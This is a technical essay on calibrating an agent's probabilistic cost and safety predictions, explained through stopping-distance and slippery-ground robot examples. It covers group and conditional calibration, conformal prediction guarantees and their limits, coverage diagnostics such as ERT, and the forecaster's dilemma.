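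Errors of different kinds can also offset each other. Gneiting and colleagues discuss a forecaster, devised by Hamill, that picks at random among three forecasts. Two have the right spread but a mean half a standard deviation too high or too low, which puts too many outcomes in the tails. The third has the right mean but a spread 30 per cent too wide, which puts too few there. All three are always wrong, but the pooled PIT distribution differs from uniform by at most 0.0032. With 10,000 outcomes, the standard error at the median is 0.005, so the PIT histogram looks flat.

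### The noise depends on the state

In the stopping example the model gets the spread wrong because it ignores the road. Elementary mechanics shows why the spread changes so much. A vehicle with speed $v$ and tyre friction coefficient $k$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2gk)$ to stop, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A small error $\delta$ in the planner's estimate of $k$ changes this distance by about

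$$\frac{v^2}{2gk^2}\,\delta.$$

At 16 metres per second, an error of 0.05 in the friction coefficient $k$ shifts the stopping point by about 1 metre when $k$ is 0.8, a typical value for dry asphalt, and by about 4 metres when $k$ is 0.4. The friction estimate is equally accurate in both cases, but halving $k$ quadruples the error in the stopping point.

A model can miss this because its designers gave it a single spread for all states or because its inputs don't include the friction. A model that learns its own summary of the state can also drop the relevant variable. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to choose between safe actions.

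Near contact or loss of grip, the shape of the distribution changes too, so a model that gets the spread right in each state can still be miscalibrated if it assumes the wrong shape. Suppose a walking robot's foot holds nine times out of ten, with 1 centimetre of noise, and otherwise slides 30 centimetres. A normal distribution with the correct mean and variance for this state has a mean of 3 centimetres, a standard deviation of 9.1 and a 0.95-quantile of about 18. Every slide exceeds that quantile, so the foot moves farther than 18 centimetres 10 per cent of the time instead of the predicted 5.

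Chung, Char and colleagues (2020) may have met the same problem in *Beyond Pinball Loss*. They used recorded data from a nuclear fusion device to compare methods for predicting ten properties of the plasma 200 milliseconds ahead. The method that Zhao and colleagues designed to improve calibration for individual cases had a quantile ECE of 8.4 to 16.9 per cent, compared with 2.3 to 4.6 per cent for the best-calibrated method overall. Chung and colleagues suspect this is because Zhao's method assumes normally distributed noise and plasma behaves in more complicated ways, but they did not test that explanation separately.

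### A cautious agent collects little data where danger lies

A flexible model could learn that stopping distances vary more on slippery roads if its training data include enough of them. With $m$ independent observations, the relative standard error of an estimated standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{2m}$. For the 20 slippery stops in a set of 1,000, that error would be about 16 per cent, which is small enough to distinguish a standard deviation of 4 metres from one of 1 metre. If the agent learns to avoid nine-tenths of the slippery roads, only 2 such stops remain, and the model has to extrapolate from stops on dry roads.

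The same caution also leaves few stops on slippery roads in the test set. Once these are 0.2 per cent of all stops, a model that never covers the outcome on slippery roads loses at most 0.18 percentage points of average coverage. So as the agent gets safer, its model can become less reliable in the dangerous states while its average calibration improves.

Collecting the missing data is expensive because it may mean crashing real machines. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw* (2025), which predicts from camera images whether a robot will stay safe, mentions the cost of labelled safety data, "especially for negative safety samples in physical systems". It adds that engineers can set up the critical situations systematically for many robots. A wet test track is an old example. These data can also go into the test set, where the tester can report the results on them separately instead of pooling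 them with the rest.

### From average to conditional calibration

Several properties are stronger than calibration on average but weaker than calibration in every state. They differ in what the tester holds fixed when comparing predictions with outcomes.

Auto-calibration holds the forecast fixed. Among all the cases that received the same predictive distribution, the outcomes must follow that distribution:

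$$F(y) = P(Y \le y \mid F) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) shows that auto-calibration implies both uniform PIT values and marginal calibration. The unfocused forecaster has uniform PIT values but is not auto-calibrated, because the outcomes after an upward shift do not follow the shifted forecast. The paper also proves that a model can have both uniform PIT values and marginal calibration without being auto-calibrated. Stated in terms of costs, its example has three possible costs and three forecasts, and the model issues each forecast a third of the time.

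| Stated chance of no, minor and severe cost | Actual chance |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

The randomised PIT values are uniform, and the average predicted probability of each outcome equals its frequency of one third. The true ECE for the event "severe cost" is also zero, because where the predicted probability is 25 per cent, the real frequencies of 40 and 10 per cent average to 25. But a planner with a risk limit of 30 per cent would permit the actions that lead to a severe cost 40 per cent of the time. Only a comparison that uses the whole forecast distinguishes the first row from the second. Allen and colleagues remark that auto-calibration is hard to assess with diagnostic plots, so in practice testers check weaker conditions that it implies.

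An auto-calibrated model can still ignore the state. The overshoot model above makes the same prediction for every stop, and the outcomes over all stops follow that prediction exactly, so it is auto-calibrated. But it fails when the tester sorts the stops by road surface. A test that uses only pairs of forecasts and outcomes cannot detect this failure. Gneiting and Resin deliberately restrict themselves to such pairs, following Dawid's principle that a forecaster's performance should be judged by forecasts and outcomes alone. That is reasonable for comparing weather services, but a tester of safety predictions should record the state next to each PIT value.

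Group calibration uses this extra information by requiring uniform PIT values within each group of states the tester chose in advance, such as dry and slippery roads. It does not imply auto-calibration. If the unfocused forecaster really does toss a coin, its errors cancel within every group of states, so it is group calibrated but not auto-calibrated.

Zhao and colleagues use this idea to train forecasters that deliberately randomise their predictions, so that no group, known or unknown, gets systematically wrong probabilities. In their simulation of a bank whose customers exploit errors in its credit-risk predictions, the bank lost less money with such a forecaster. However, the protection holds only on average over the random draws, and a planner sees the result of the draw before it acts. Suppose the planner compares two equally risky actions, each with its own unfocused forecast of the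 cost, and picks the one with the lower stated 0.95-quantile. Three times out of four, the chosen forecast has a downward shift, and the cost exceeds the stated quantile 7 per cent of the time instead of 5. With many actions to choose from, this rate approaches 9 per cent.

Group calibration does not imply calibration in each state, because errors can cancel within groups. Suppose half of the driving is on wet roads and half on dry, and half of each is on bends. A model shifts its cost predictions down on wet bends and dry straights, and up on dry bends and wet straights, in the pattern of the unfocused forecaster. Each of the four groups (wet, dry, bend and straight) contains both errors in equal amounts, so the PIT values are exactly uniform in all four. On wet bends, however, costs exceed their stated 0.95-quantile 9 per cent of the time. To find the error, a tester would have to think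 of checking road surface and road shape in combination.

Zhao and colleagues therefore define adversarial group calibration, which requires the distribution of PIT values to be within a distance $\varepsilon$ of uniform in every set of states $S$ with $P(X \in S) \ge \delta$. A large $\delta$ can mask poor calibration in rare, dangerous states. In the stopping example, with $\delta$ at 2 per cent, the worst group consists of the slippery stops, and the 90 per cent intervals cover 33 per cent of its outcomes. With $\delta$ at 20 per cent, any group that includes all the slippery stops must also include at least nine times as many dry stops, and its coverage is at least 85 per cent.

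Conditional calibration removes the minimum group size. Without further assumptions, no finite test can confirm that a model with no randomness of its own is conditionally calibrated.

### Why a correction by probability level cannot help

The usual recalibration changes each PIT value $Z$ to $R(Z)$, whatever the state. For a continuous, strictly increasing $R$, the new values are uniform in state $x$ exactly when

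$$P(Z \le p \mid X = x) = R(p) \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The left side has to be the same function in every state, so a single correction achieves conditional calibration only if the model was wrong in the same way everywhere, for instance if it understated every standard deviation by half.

The stopping example violates this condition. The pooled model is already calibrated on average, so $R$ is the identity and recalibration has no effect. The model that predicts a standard deviation of 1 metre everywhere is slightly overconfident on average, so recalibration widens its 90 per cent intervals from ±1.64 to ±1.70 metres, which raises coverage on slippery roads from 31.9 to 33.0 per cent. No other choice of $R$ would calibrate the predictions on both surfaces, because both surfaces get the same quantile $q$, and $\Phi(q)$ and $\Phi(q/4)$ can both equal $p$ only at the median.

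A tester could widen every interval until coverage on slippery roads reaches 90 per cent. The half-width would be 6.58 metres on all roads, and average coverage would be 99.8 per cent. The vehicle would stop almost 5 metres further from every van than it does now, to allow for a hazard absent from 98 per cent of its stops. The more flexible correction of Kuleshov and Deshpande does not help either, because the forecasts are identical on both surfaces. A useful correction needs the road surface as an input and enough slippery stops to fit it.

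### Evidence on the worst groups

Chung and colleagues tested whether recalibration improves more than the average. They applied the method of Kuleshov and colleagues to neural networks on eight standard regression datasets, and measured adversarial group calibration as follows:

1. Choose ten group sizes, evenly spaced from 1 to 100 per cent of the test set.
2. For each size, draw 20 groups at random from the test set.
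3. Compute the quantile ECE of each group at the levels 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99.
4. Record the largest of the 20 errors.

Chung and colleagues report detailed results for a network trained on the interval score and say that the other methods followed the same pattern. Recalibration lowered the average error on all eight datasets, for example from 5.0 to 2.6 per cent on wine quality and from 2.9 to 1.1 per cent on Kin8nm, a simulated robot arm. It also widened the intervals on six of the eight. The worst-group error improved little or not at all, except on the Naval dataset, where the average error had also fallen the most. They take this as a sign that recalibration had not brought the models closer to the true distribution in each case, and report that Zhao and colleagues had observed the same.

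The conclusion agrees with the argument about $R$, but the experiment supports it less strongly than it appears to. The groups are random, so they are unrelated to the state. If the test cases are independent and the pooled PIT values are uniform, the values in a random group are independent uniform draws even when the model is badly wrong in some states, as the overshoot model is. The measure therefore cannot distinguish such a model from one that is right in every state.

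It does pick up sampling noise. For a perfectly calibrated model and $n$ cases, the expected quantile ECE is about $0.31/\sqrt n$. Kin8nm has 8,192 examples, and a tenth of them formed the test set, so a perfect model would score about 1.1 per cent, the same as the recalibrated network. A random group of 12 per cent of that test set has about 98 cases and an expected error of 3.2 per cent, and the worst of 20 such groups would have a higher error still. This noise could easily hide an improvement of under 2 points in the average, especially on the smaller datasets.

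A test for dangerous states must group cases by state. Chung and colleagues do this in training, but not in this measurement. Their "group batching" sorts training cases by one input at a time and fits the model on consecutive blocks, so that each block holds similar cases. With this change, the average error fell on six of eight datasets for one training loss and seven of eight for another.

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, find the groups by training a classifier to predict from the state whether the outcome will fall inside its interval. If coverage is 90 per cent in every state, no classifier can do better on new data than a constant prediction of 90 per cent, so any real improvement means that coverage differs from 90 per cent in some states. In the stopping example, a classifier that receives the road surface would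 predict 91 per cent on dry roads and 33 per cent on slippery ones. The mean absolute difference from 90 per cent would be 2.3 percentage points, half of it from the dry roads. If the differences are squared, the slippery roads account for 98 per cent of the total.

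## Can calibration in each state be guaranteed, or at least measured?

No method can guarantee calibration in every state from finite data, unless it assumes something about how outcomes depend on the state or gives uselessly wide predictions. Designers can guarantee calibration on average across states, and for groups of states that they choose in advance. Testers can measure how much coverage varies between states, which can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none.

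### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn any model's predictions into intervals with guaranteed average coverage. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Fit the model $\hat\mu$ on one part of the data.
2. On $n$ further cases, the calibration set, compute the errors $R_i = |y_i - \hat\mu(x_i)|$.
3. Sort the errors and let $\hat q$ be the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest.
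4. In a new state $x$, predict the interval $\hat\mu(x) \pm \hat q$.

With 999 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, $\hat q$ is the 900th smallest error. Suppose that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it is among the 900 smallest with a probability of 90 per cent. In general,

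$$P\big(Y \in \hat C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) stress in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that this holds whatever algorithm produced the model. A poor model gets wide intervals. With fewer than nine calibration cases, the required rank is higher than $n$, so a 90 per cent interval is infinite. For a cost, the designer can sort the signed errors $y_i - \hat\mu(x_i)$ instead and predict only an upper limit.

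The guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as over states. Random variation between calibration sets has little effect on coverage if the sets are large. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) cites a bound of $e^{-2n\gamma^2}$ on the probability that coverage falls more than $\gamma$ below its target. With 999 calibration cases and a 90 per cent target, the chance of less than 85 per cent coverage is at most 0.7 per cent.

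The more serious weakness is that split conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over states. In the previous section's stopping example, where 2 per cent of stops are on slippery roads, it would give about the same ±1.70 metre intervals as the pooled model, which cover only 33 per cent of the slippery stops. The designer can make the intervals vary with the state by dividing each error by the model's predicted standard deviation before sorting. This helps only if the model already predicts a larger spread where its errors are larger.

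### Why no method can cover every state

A method that guarantees at least 90 per cent coverage in almost every individual state, whatever the distribution of the data, must give infinitely long intervals wherever the state varies continuously. Vovk (2012) showed this in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, as did Lei and Wasserman (2012) in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*.

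1. Choose a state and a neighbourhood around it so small that only one case in a million falls inside.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one, except that inside this neighbourhood the outcomes are spread evenly over a range of length $L$.
3. In either world, a calibration set of 1,000 cases has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of containing nothing from the neighbourhood. The method then has no way to tell the two worlds apart, so it produces the same intervals in both.
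4. In the second world, an interval in the neighbourhood needs to contain 90 per cent of the range on average. In the real world its expected length must therefore be at least about $0.899\,L$.
5. Since $L$ can be any number, the expected length is infinite.

If the outcome has a bounded range, the same argument gives intervals that are finite but too wide to be useful. For a gap that must lie between 0 and 50 metres, the intervals would average about 45 metres in length. Barber and colleagues mention an even less informative way to meet the guarantee, which is to predict the whole real line with probability 90 per cent and the empty set otherwise.

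By the same argument, a test with 1,000 cases would give the same result in both worlds at least 99.9 per cent of the time, so it cannot prove that coverage is right in every state.

There are two ways around the result. If a state has positive probability, as when the only input is whether the road is wet or dry, cases from exactly that state recur and the method can learn from them. Otherwise the designer can assume that the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the state, so that cases from nearby states are informative about it. Under such conditions, Lei and Wasserman construct intervals whose coverage in each state approaches the target as the amount of data grows. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for a vehicle on a uniform road, but it fails at the edge of a patch of ice, where the stopping distance jumps within a few centimetres.

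### Covering every group above a minimum size

Barber and colleagues studied a weaker guarantee, which requires coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ in every group of states that occurs with frequency at least $\delta$. This is close to the adversarial group calibration described in the previous section.

One way to guarantee coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ in every group of frequency $\delta$ is to require an average coverage of $1-\alpha\delta$. A miss rate above $\alpha$ in any such group would by itself push the overall miss rate above $\alpha\delta$. For 90 per cent coverage in every group of 2 per cent, the average coverage has to be $1 - 0.1 \times 0.02 = 99.8$ per cent. If the errors are normal with the same spread everywhere, the intervals are then 1.88 times as wide as ordinary 90 per cent intervals. Split conformal prediction also needs at least 499 calibration cases to give a finite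 interval at this level.

This approach looks crude, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. Let $L_P(p)$ be the shortest average length that achieves an average coverage of $p$ when the distribution $P$ is fully known. If the state is continuous, any method that keeps the promise for all distributions has

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{length}\big] \ge \inf_{0\le c\le 1}\; \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\; L_P(1-c\,\alpha\delta).$$

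At $c=1$, the right-hand side is the length needed for $1-\alpha\delta$ average coverage. Smaller values of $c$ allow for methods that sometimes predict an empty interval.

To see why the result is plausible, we can treat a list of a billion recorded stops as the whole population. Each state appears on the list once, with one outcome, so a fixed set of intervals either always covers that outcome or never does. A sample of 1,000 stops from the list would almost never contain the same stop twice, so a method could not distinguish the list from real driving. We can then put all the missed stops into one group, adding covered stops if necessary to bring it up to 2 per cent of the list. The group's miss rate is at most 10 per cent only if the misses are at most 0.2 per cent of all stops.

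In the stopping example, a designer who knew that the road surface mattered would use intervals of ±1.64 metres on dry roads and ±6.58 metres on slippery ones, with an average half-width of 1.74 metres. If the state also includes continuous quantities such as speed, the bound implies that any method that protects every 2 per cent group needs an average half-width of at least about 3.3 metres. Split conformal prediction at the 99.8 per cent level would use ±6.58 metres on every road. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) likewise describes guarantees of this kind as a trivial corollary of ordinary conformal prediction.

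Most of the groups that make the guarantee so demanding are arbitrary collections of unrelated states. A designer who cares only about particular groups, and can name them before calibrating, can do much better.

### Groups named in advance

In the simplest case, the designer divides the states into groups, such as dry and slippery roads, and runs split conformal prediction separately in each. This guarantees average coverage within each group and is called Mondrian conformal prediction. Lei and Wasserman explain that the impossibility result does not apply here because each group has a positive probability and so supplies repeated observations.

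However, a rare group has few calibration examples. Of 1,000 calibration stops, about 20 are on slippery roads, and the threshold for those roads is the 19th smallest of their 20 errors. The guarantee still holds on average over calibration sets, but coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. There is a 7 per cent chance that the true coverage on slippery roads is below 80 per cent.

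Groups can also overlap, as wet roads and bends do. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each sufficiently common group and give each state the largest threshold of any group it belongs to. This is safe, but the intervals can be very wide when there are many groups. They are close to the best of their type if the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the collection of groups, a measure of its complexity, is much smaller than $\delta n/\log^2 n$. For groups of 2 per cent ($\delta = 0.02$), this number is only about 0.4 with $n = 1{,}000$ calibration cases and 15 with $n = 100{,}000$. The collection of all balls in a state space with $d$ variables has a VC dimension of $d+1$, so even this simple collection needs a large calibration set.

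A more flexible approach replaces groups with functions of the state. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, point out that a miss rate $\alpha(x)$ of at most $\alpha$ in almost every state is equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,(\alpha(X)-\alpha)\big] \le 0 \quad \text{for every function } f \ge 0.$$

This condition is achievable if we require it only for a chosen class of functions. For example, if $f$ is 1 on slippery roads and 0 elsewhere, the condition limits the miss rate on slippery roads. Researchers in algorithmic fairness call such conditions multiaccuracy. Multicalibration usually means a stricter version, in which the condition must hold separately for each predicted value within each group. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) achieves the weighted condition for linear combinations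 of a finite set of functions. For richer classes, such as all functions that change gradually with the state, it bounds the remaining error.

Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, use one regression for all predictions, where the method of Gibbs and colleagues solves a new one for each. A planner that evaluates thousands of candidate actions per second would benefit from this. The procedure is:

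1. Choose $d$ functions, for example one indicator for each of the groups wet, dry, bend and straight.
2. Compute the error of every calibration case.
3. Fit a threshold that is a weighted sum of the $d$ functions, by minimising the total pinball loss at level $1-\alpha$.
4. For a new case, include every outcome whose error would be at or below the threshold.

Step 3 works because the pinball loss is smallest at the correct quantile. The fit can shift all the thresholds in any named group together, so when the loss is minimized, a fraction $\alpha$ of each group's errors lies above their thresholds, even when groups overlap.

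This does not extend to intersections such as the wet bends in the previous section. To cover those, the designer would have to add them as a fifth group. The functions can also take values between 0 and 1, so a vehicle that estimates a 30 per cent chance of ice can count the case as 30 per cent slippery.

Bairaktari and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at the best possible rate, but their general bound is weak for rare groups because it limits a group's coverage error multiplied by the group's frequency. For a group that makes up 2 per cent of cases, using this bound to prove coverage to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence would take at least 7 million calibration cases. Actual errors may be much smaller than this worst-case bound. For a few separate groups, calibrating each on its own gives a stronger guarantee from far less data.

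### Limiting the variation without naming groups

Lee and Ren suggest limiting the average of a power of the miss rate. Their method draws a function $f$ at random, typically a bell-shaped weight centred on some state, and considers the miss rate $\bar\alpha(f)$ of cases weighted by $f$. For a chosen power $k$ it guarantees, apart from a small error in normalising the weights,

$$\mathbb{E}_f\big[\bar\alpha(f)^k\big] \le \alpha^k.$$

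With $k = 1$ and suitable weights, this is ordinary average coverage. Larger values of $k$ penalise large miss rates more heavily. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $k = 2$, at most a quarter of the weighted neighbourhoods can have a miss rate of 20 per cent or more, and with $k = 3$ at most an eighth can.

The method estimates a squared miss rate by applying the same random weight to two calibration cases and checking whether both are misses. It needs neighbourhoods because a continuous state never recurs exactly. The guarantee therefore applies to a miss rate smoothed over nearby states. For example, a patch of ice much smaller than the neighbourhood is averaged with the dry road around it.

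Even without smoothing, rare groups are only modestly protected. A group of frequency $w$ can have a miss rate of up to $\alpha\,w^{-1/k}$. For a 2 per cent group at $\alpha = 0.1$, this is 71 per cent with $k=2$ and 37 per cent with $k=3$. The table applies each type of guarantee to the stopping example, assuming unlimited calibration data and neighbourhoods that never mix the two surfaces.

| Guarantee, with a 90% target | Half-width on dry roads | Half-width on slippery roads | Coverage on slippery roads |
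|---|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 1.70 m | 1.70 m | 33% |
| Lee and Ren, $k=2$ | 1.98 m | 1.98 m | 38% |
| Lee and Ren, $k=3$ | 3.60 m | 3.60 m | 63% |
| Every group of at least 2% | 6.58 m | 6.58 m | 90% |
| Dry and slippery roads, named in advance | 1.64 m | 6.58 m | 90% |

Only the approach in the last row protects the vehicle on slippery roads without making it stop far short on dry ones. It requires the designer to know that the road surface matters and the vehicle to be able to detect the surface.

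### Searching for states with poor coverage

When the designer doesn't know which states matter, a tester can look for them in held-out data. Braun and colleagues compare several diagnostics, which differ mainly in how they form groups.

The coverage gap sorts the test cases into clusters $g$ of similar states, usually with an automatic clustering algorithm, and averages the deviations:

$$\text{CovGap} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\big|\,C_g - (1-\alpha)\,\big|,$$

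where $C_g$ is the fraction of outcomes in cluster $g$ that fall inside their intervals and $G$ is the number of clusters.

A tester can look for regions where coverage is low by measuring worst-slab coverage. A slab is the set of states for which some weighted sum of the features lies between two limits, such as all states with a speed between 14 and 16 metres per second. The tester tries many random sets of weights and reports the lowest coverage found in any slab that holds at least a minimum share of the test cases.

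Measuring coverage by interval size means grouping cases by the width of their intervals and computing coverage in each group. This can reveal that a model is overconfident when its intervals are narrow. It reveals nothing in the stopping example, because all the intervals have the same width.

Excess risk of the target coverage (ERT) is the classifier test from the previous section. Let $Z$ be 1 if the outcome falls inside its interval and 0 if it does not, and let $h(x)$ be the coverage that the classifier predicts in state $x$. The tester trains the classifier on some of the test cases and applies it to the others. In the version that Braun and colleagues recommend, L1-ERT, each case contributes

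$$\text{sgn}\big(h(x) - (1-\alpha)\big)\,\big(Z - (1-\alpha)\big).$$

At a 90 per cent target, a miss contributes $+0.9$ if the classifier predicted coverage below 90 per cent and $-0.9$ if it predicted coverage above. A hit contributes $-0.1$ or $+0.1$ respectively. The average over cases estimates the mean absolute difference between each state's coverage and the target. This estimate is too low on average if the classifier picks the wrong side of the target in some states. The binless calibration error of Berta and colleagues uses the same technique and has the same bias.

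Braun and colleagues tested the diagnostics on artificial data with eight features, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The outcome was normally distributed with mean zero, and its spread depended only on the first feature, rising from 0.5 in the middle of the range to 2.5 at the ends. They compared constant-width intervals from split conformal prediction, calibrated on 3,000 cases, with perfect intervals that used the true spread. The table shows the average results for 1,500 test cases and a 90 per cent target.

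| Diagnostic | Constant-width intervals | Perfect intervals | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap over clusters | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Lowest coverage in any cluster | 0.868 | 0.881 | 0.90 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.740 | 0.790 | 0.90 |
| Gap by interval size | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0 |
| L1-ERT | 0.091 | −0.005 | 0 |

The true mean deviation of the constant-width intervals was 0.098. L1-ERT came close to this value, but the coverage gap was only 0.016, less than a fifth of it. With eight features, the clusters mixed cases from the middle and the ends of the one feature that mattered, so errors cancelled within them. Most of the 0.016 is sampling noise, since perfect intervals scored 0.014.

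Worst-slab coverage, by contrast, makes intervals look worse than they are, and was only 79 per cent for perfect intervals. Coverage measured on a slab with 75 test cases has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a search through thousands of slabs will find one with unusually many misses by chance. The measure was still misleading with 50,000 cases. A tester could remove most of this bias by choosing the slab on one half of the data and measuring its coverage on the other.

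Braun and colleagues also grouped cases by outcome, which again made the perfect intervals look faulty. Extreme outcomes fall outside even perfect intervals, so a group made up of them always has poor coverage.

ERT depends on how good the classifier is. On eight real datasets, boosted decision trees recovered on average 69 per cent of the highest L1-ERT that any method found with any amount of test data, while a classifier based on clusters recovered 34 per cent. A low ERT may therefore mean only that the classifier missed the pattern.

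### What an average deviation hides

Even with a perfect classifier, L1-ERT averages over states, so rare states have little effect on it. The mean deviation in the stopping example is 2.3 percentage points, which gives an L1-ERT of only 0.023. A model with 92.3 per cent coverage on half the roads and 87.7 per cent on the other half would get the same score, although its intervals would be adequate everywhere.

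Squaring the deviations separates these two models, with 0.0066 for the stopping example and 0.0005 for the other. Colombo proposes a similar measure, the variance $V$ of coverage across states, and proves that outside a fraction $\delta$ of states, coverage is at least

$$1-\alpha-\sqrt{V\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}.$$

With $\delta$ at 2 per cent and $V = 0.0066$, this is 33 per cent, exactly the coverage on slippery roads.

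$V$ is hard to estimate. Colombo estimates the coverage in each state from the nearest cases, about six of them in a set of 1,000. Even if 90 per cent intervals had the correct coverage in every state, noise alone would give estimates from six neighbours a variance of $0.09/6 = 0.015$, more than twice the true value in the stopping example. Colombo's estimates for 95 per cent intervals on four datasets, between 0.007 and 0.015, are not much above what noise would produce. The squared version of ERT avoids being inflated by noise because it tests the classifier on new cases, but it needs more data than L1-ERT because the classifier has to predict the amount of coverage as well as whether it is above or below the target.

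Braun and colleagues also split ERT into an over-coverage and an under-coverage term. For L1-ERT, the under-coverage term includes only the cases where the classifier predicts coverage below the target. In the stopping example, this term is about 0.011, smaller than the full L1-ERT of 0.023 but much easier to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 test stops, the full L1-ERT is about 2.4 standard errors from zero. If the classifier predicts under-coverage for exactly the 20 slippery stops, the under-coverage term is more than eight times the standard deviation it would have if those stops really had 90 per cent coverage. The other 980 stops then add noise only to the total. Dividing the under-coverage term by the share of cases it includes gives their average shortfall in coverage, 57 percentage points.

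The classifier's predictions also show where the failures are. Braun and colleagues suggest using $h(x)$ as an estimate of the coverage in state $x$, so that a "90 per cent" interval on a slippery road would come with a warning that its coverage is about 33 per cent. A tester can also list the states with the lowest predictions, look for what they have in common, and measure coverage on new cases of that kind. This coverage is a proportion with the usual standard error, and the tester can add the group to those named for calibration.

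For a cost limit, the test should again be one-sided. $Z$ records whether the cost was at or below its stated 0.95-quantile, and the target is 0.95. The classifier still needs enough examples of a state to isolate it. In a five-part split of 1,000 stops, each training set has about 16 slippery stops, so a decision tree whose leaves must each hold at least 20 cases cannot isolate them.

### A robot on slippery ground

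*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) applies separate thresholds to a learned-uncertainty problem much like the stopping example. The simulated robot moves in a plane and controls its acceleration. Its dynamics model was correct on normal ground but didn't account for slippery ground, which amplified the robot's movements by a factor of 1.3.

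Their method, OCULAR, finds the groups automatically from what the robot sees:

1. Convert the camera's depth and labelled images into a map of the ground ahead, and compress it to six numbers with a neural network.
2. Fit a decision tree that uses these numbers, the velocity and the action to separate cases with large model errors from cases with small ones.
3. On calibration data that the tree has not seen, run split conformal prediction separately in each leaf of the tree.
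4. In operation, find the leaf for the current case and scale the model's predicted covariance by that leaf's factor.

OCULAR's groups depend on the appearance of the ground, not its location, so it can use calibration data from other places. Marques and Berenson tested it on four maps, each time calibrating only on the other three. They compared it with the uncalibrated model, with a single conformal threshold, and with LUCCa, an earlier method that forms groups by position, velocity and action. The single threshold and LUCCa used calibration data from the test map itself. The table gives the range of results over the four maps for 90 per cent prediction regions. It compares the median volume of each region with the smallest volume that would give 90 per cent coverage if the model's own region were rescaled.

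| Method | Coverage, normal ground | Coverage, slippery ground | Relative volume, normal ground | Relative volume, slippery ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated model | 90% | 6% | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| One conformal threshold | 100% | 62–72% | 40–53 | 0.67–0.89 |
| LUCCa | 91% | 93–94% | 1.06–1.11 | 1.11–1.14 |
| OCULAR | 91% | 91–94% | 1.00–1.05 | 1.11–1.15 |

The single threshold made the regions far too large on normal ground and too small on slippery ground. If its overall coverage was close to the 90 per cent target, between a quarter and a third of the cases were on slippery ground. If slippery ground had been as rare as the slippery roads in the stopping example, a single threshold would probably have done much worse on it.

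The dynamics model was not trained on slippery ground, but the calibration data included it. Marques and Berenson assume that the calibration cases are exchangeable with the test cases, so the robot must already have driven on ice that looks and behaves like the ice it will meet. The hazard must also be common enough to get its own leaf in the tree, or the tree will have to group it with other conditions. Each leaf needed at least 300 cases, about 0.2 per cent of the roughly 160,000 that they used to fit the tree for one of the maps.

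The guarantee for each leaf is also an average, taken over all the states and actions in that leaf. The coverage figures are averages within each type of ground, so coverage could be poor at high speed on ice without this showing in the figures. Marques and Berenson computed them on a regular grid of positions, velocities and accelerations, but a planner would choose some of those combinations far more often than others.

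## How is calibration checked for rare and very high costs?

The previous section's tests group cases by their state, such as the road surface, which the vehicle could detect before it acted. If a model predicts the true distribution in every state, its predictions also match the outcomes in any group that a tester selects by state. After an accident, people tend to group cases by outcome instead, and ask whether the model predicted the collisions that happened. This selects cases in which chance pushed the cost up, so even a perfect model appears to have underestimated it.

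A tester can pick out a rare state and check coverage there, but checking calibration for a rare outcome, such as a very high cost, requires other methods.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, named this problem and measured its effects. To see how it arises, suppose that a cost is the sum of a predictable part $\mu$ and unpredictable noise, and that the two are independent and standard normal. A perfect model knows $\mu$ and states a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1. Among the cases where the cost turned out to be $y$, its predicted mean averages

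$$\mathbb{E}[\mu \mid Y=y] = \frac{\text{Var}(\mu)}{\text{Var}(\mu)+\text{Var}(\text{noise})}\,y = \frac{y}{2}.$$

When the actual cost is 4, the perfect model's predicted mean averages only 2, and only 31 per cent of these costs are at or below the model's 0.95-quantiles. An investigator who looked only at these cases would call the model dangerously overconfident, although no model with the same information could do better.

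In a simulation, Lerch and colleagues gave the predictable part of the outcome a variance of 1/3 and the noise a variance of 2/3. They compared the perfect forecaster with a climatological one and with an "extremist", whose predicted mean is always 2.5 too high. The table gives the average CRPS, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
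| Climatological | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist forecaster scores best on the extreme outcomes, even though it is by far the worst overall. A forecaster who knows that only violations will count does best by always reporting the distribution of costs given a violation, which means predicting a violation every time. Retraining a cost model only on accident records would produce the same kind of model, and a planner that used it would not permit any action.

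The problem also appears in real data. When Lerch and colleagues scored four models of US inflation on only the quarters with high inflation, all four seemed better at predicting a year ahead than at predicting the current quarter.

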